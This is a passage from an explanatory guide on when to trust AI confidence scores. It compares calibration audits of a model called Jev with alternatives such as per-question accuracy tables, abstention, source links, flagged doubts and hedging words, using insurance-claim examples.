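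The audits support a narrower claim than TypeSafe's, that Jev often ranks answers usefully but its probabilities may need correction before anyone reads them literally. These tests used version 1.13 or covered only the weeks after its release, so TypeSafe may improve the calibration, though Molas's objection would still apply.

### Other things to put on the screen

A buyer who wants to know when to trust an AI system can use more than confidence scores. B Murthy and Sanneman (2025) argue in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust* that these scores cover only one part of what makes a response trustworthy. A claims handler may get more help from information about the kind of question or the evidence in the file than from a score.

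**Accuracy by type of question** is the easiest alternative to check. Rafe and Das's results for Jev show how much accuracy can vary within one set of documents. The last column gives the share of "yes" answers a person would have to read for at least 90% of the final "yes" answers to be right.

| What Jev looked for | "Yes" answers that were right | Real cases that it found | "Yes" answers to review |
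| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal on the road | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| A driver who fled | 99% | 96% | 0% |
| A medical emergency | 78% | 91% | 14% |
| A vehicle defect | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| Driving the wrong way | 42% | 68% | 72% |
| No seat belt | 29% | 100% | 64% |

An agency could use this table to assign staff without putting a number beside each answer. But reviewing the "yes" answers can't find cases that the model missed. The vehicle-defect question needs no review by this measure, although Jev missed nearly half of the defects. The figures for rare events are also uncertain; for example, only five of the labelled reports mentioned a missing seat belt.

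If the insurer's handlers were told that 96% of burst dates and 81% of repair totals were right in the last test, they would know to check repair totals first. They wouldn't know which burst dates were more likely to be wrong, and showing that is the only reason to prefer a confidence number for each answer.

**Abstaining** works if the model abstains when it should, and a buyer has to test this as carefully as a percentage. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, most models answered almost every question, even when a mistake carried a large penalty. The insurer can instead decide when to withhold an answer by hiding those with confidence below a tested threshold. A form also needs an option for claims that fit none of the categories, though GPT-5 often failed to use a similar option on medical questions.

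Links to sources let handlers check statements. A link to page 31, where the plumber gives the date as 8 March, would have exposed the mistake that led the insurer to refuse the second kitchen claim. But a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the statement. The insurer could sample links and count how often this happens. Handlers also need time to open the links.

**Naming the doubtful part** is even more useful, if the model names the right part, as in the earlier summary that pointed out two conflicting invoices. Software can find some conflicts without a confidence rating from the model by comparing every date and amount in the summary with those in the documents, but it won't find a fact that is missing from both.

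Hedging words read more naturally than percentages but bring back Kent's problem. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reports that the intelligence staff he surveyed generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few similar words but disagreed about many others. An insurer that uses words should define them as ranges and test the ranges. In Tao and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini's hedges ranked answers about as well as its stated numbers on SimpleQA and clearly worse on the other two sets.

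**Showing no number** makes sense if someone checks every answer anyway, or if the number has failed the test. It may also make sense where a threshold has already sorted the cases, because Agarwal and colleagues found almost no further benefit from showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases.

### When a rough number is better than none

Kent's board would have done better with a rough number. A member who said "about 65%, give or take 15" would have discovered the disagreement before the estimate went out, and somebody could later have compared the figure with what happened. A phrase that can mean anything from 20% to 80% hides disagreement and is almost impossible to score. "This appears to be correct" has the same problems when a model writes it under every summary.

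A rough number can also help people decide what to check first. Jev's scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on the banking messages were about 20 points too high, but someone who checked the lowest scores first would have found many errors.

Whether a poor number does harm depends on what people would do without it. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, using an uninformative score cost the insurer slightly less than having no review, but far more than checking everything. A rough number can therefore do little harm in an office that currently checks nothing, but it can do a great deal if careful staff stop checking because of it.

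A rough confidence number isn't useful when it has no relation to correctness, as on the empathy task, or when an exact rule depends on it. A rule that pays claims above 95% treats 94% and 96% differently, which makes little sense if the number could be off by 20 points. A rough number also isn't useful when nobody records outcomes. Kent's figure of 65% would have become useful if it had been compared with many other forecasts, and people learn how far to trust an AI's confidence by finding out which answers were right.
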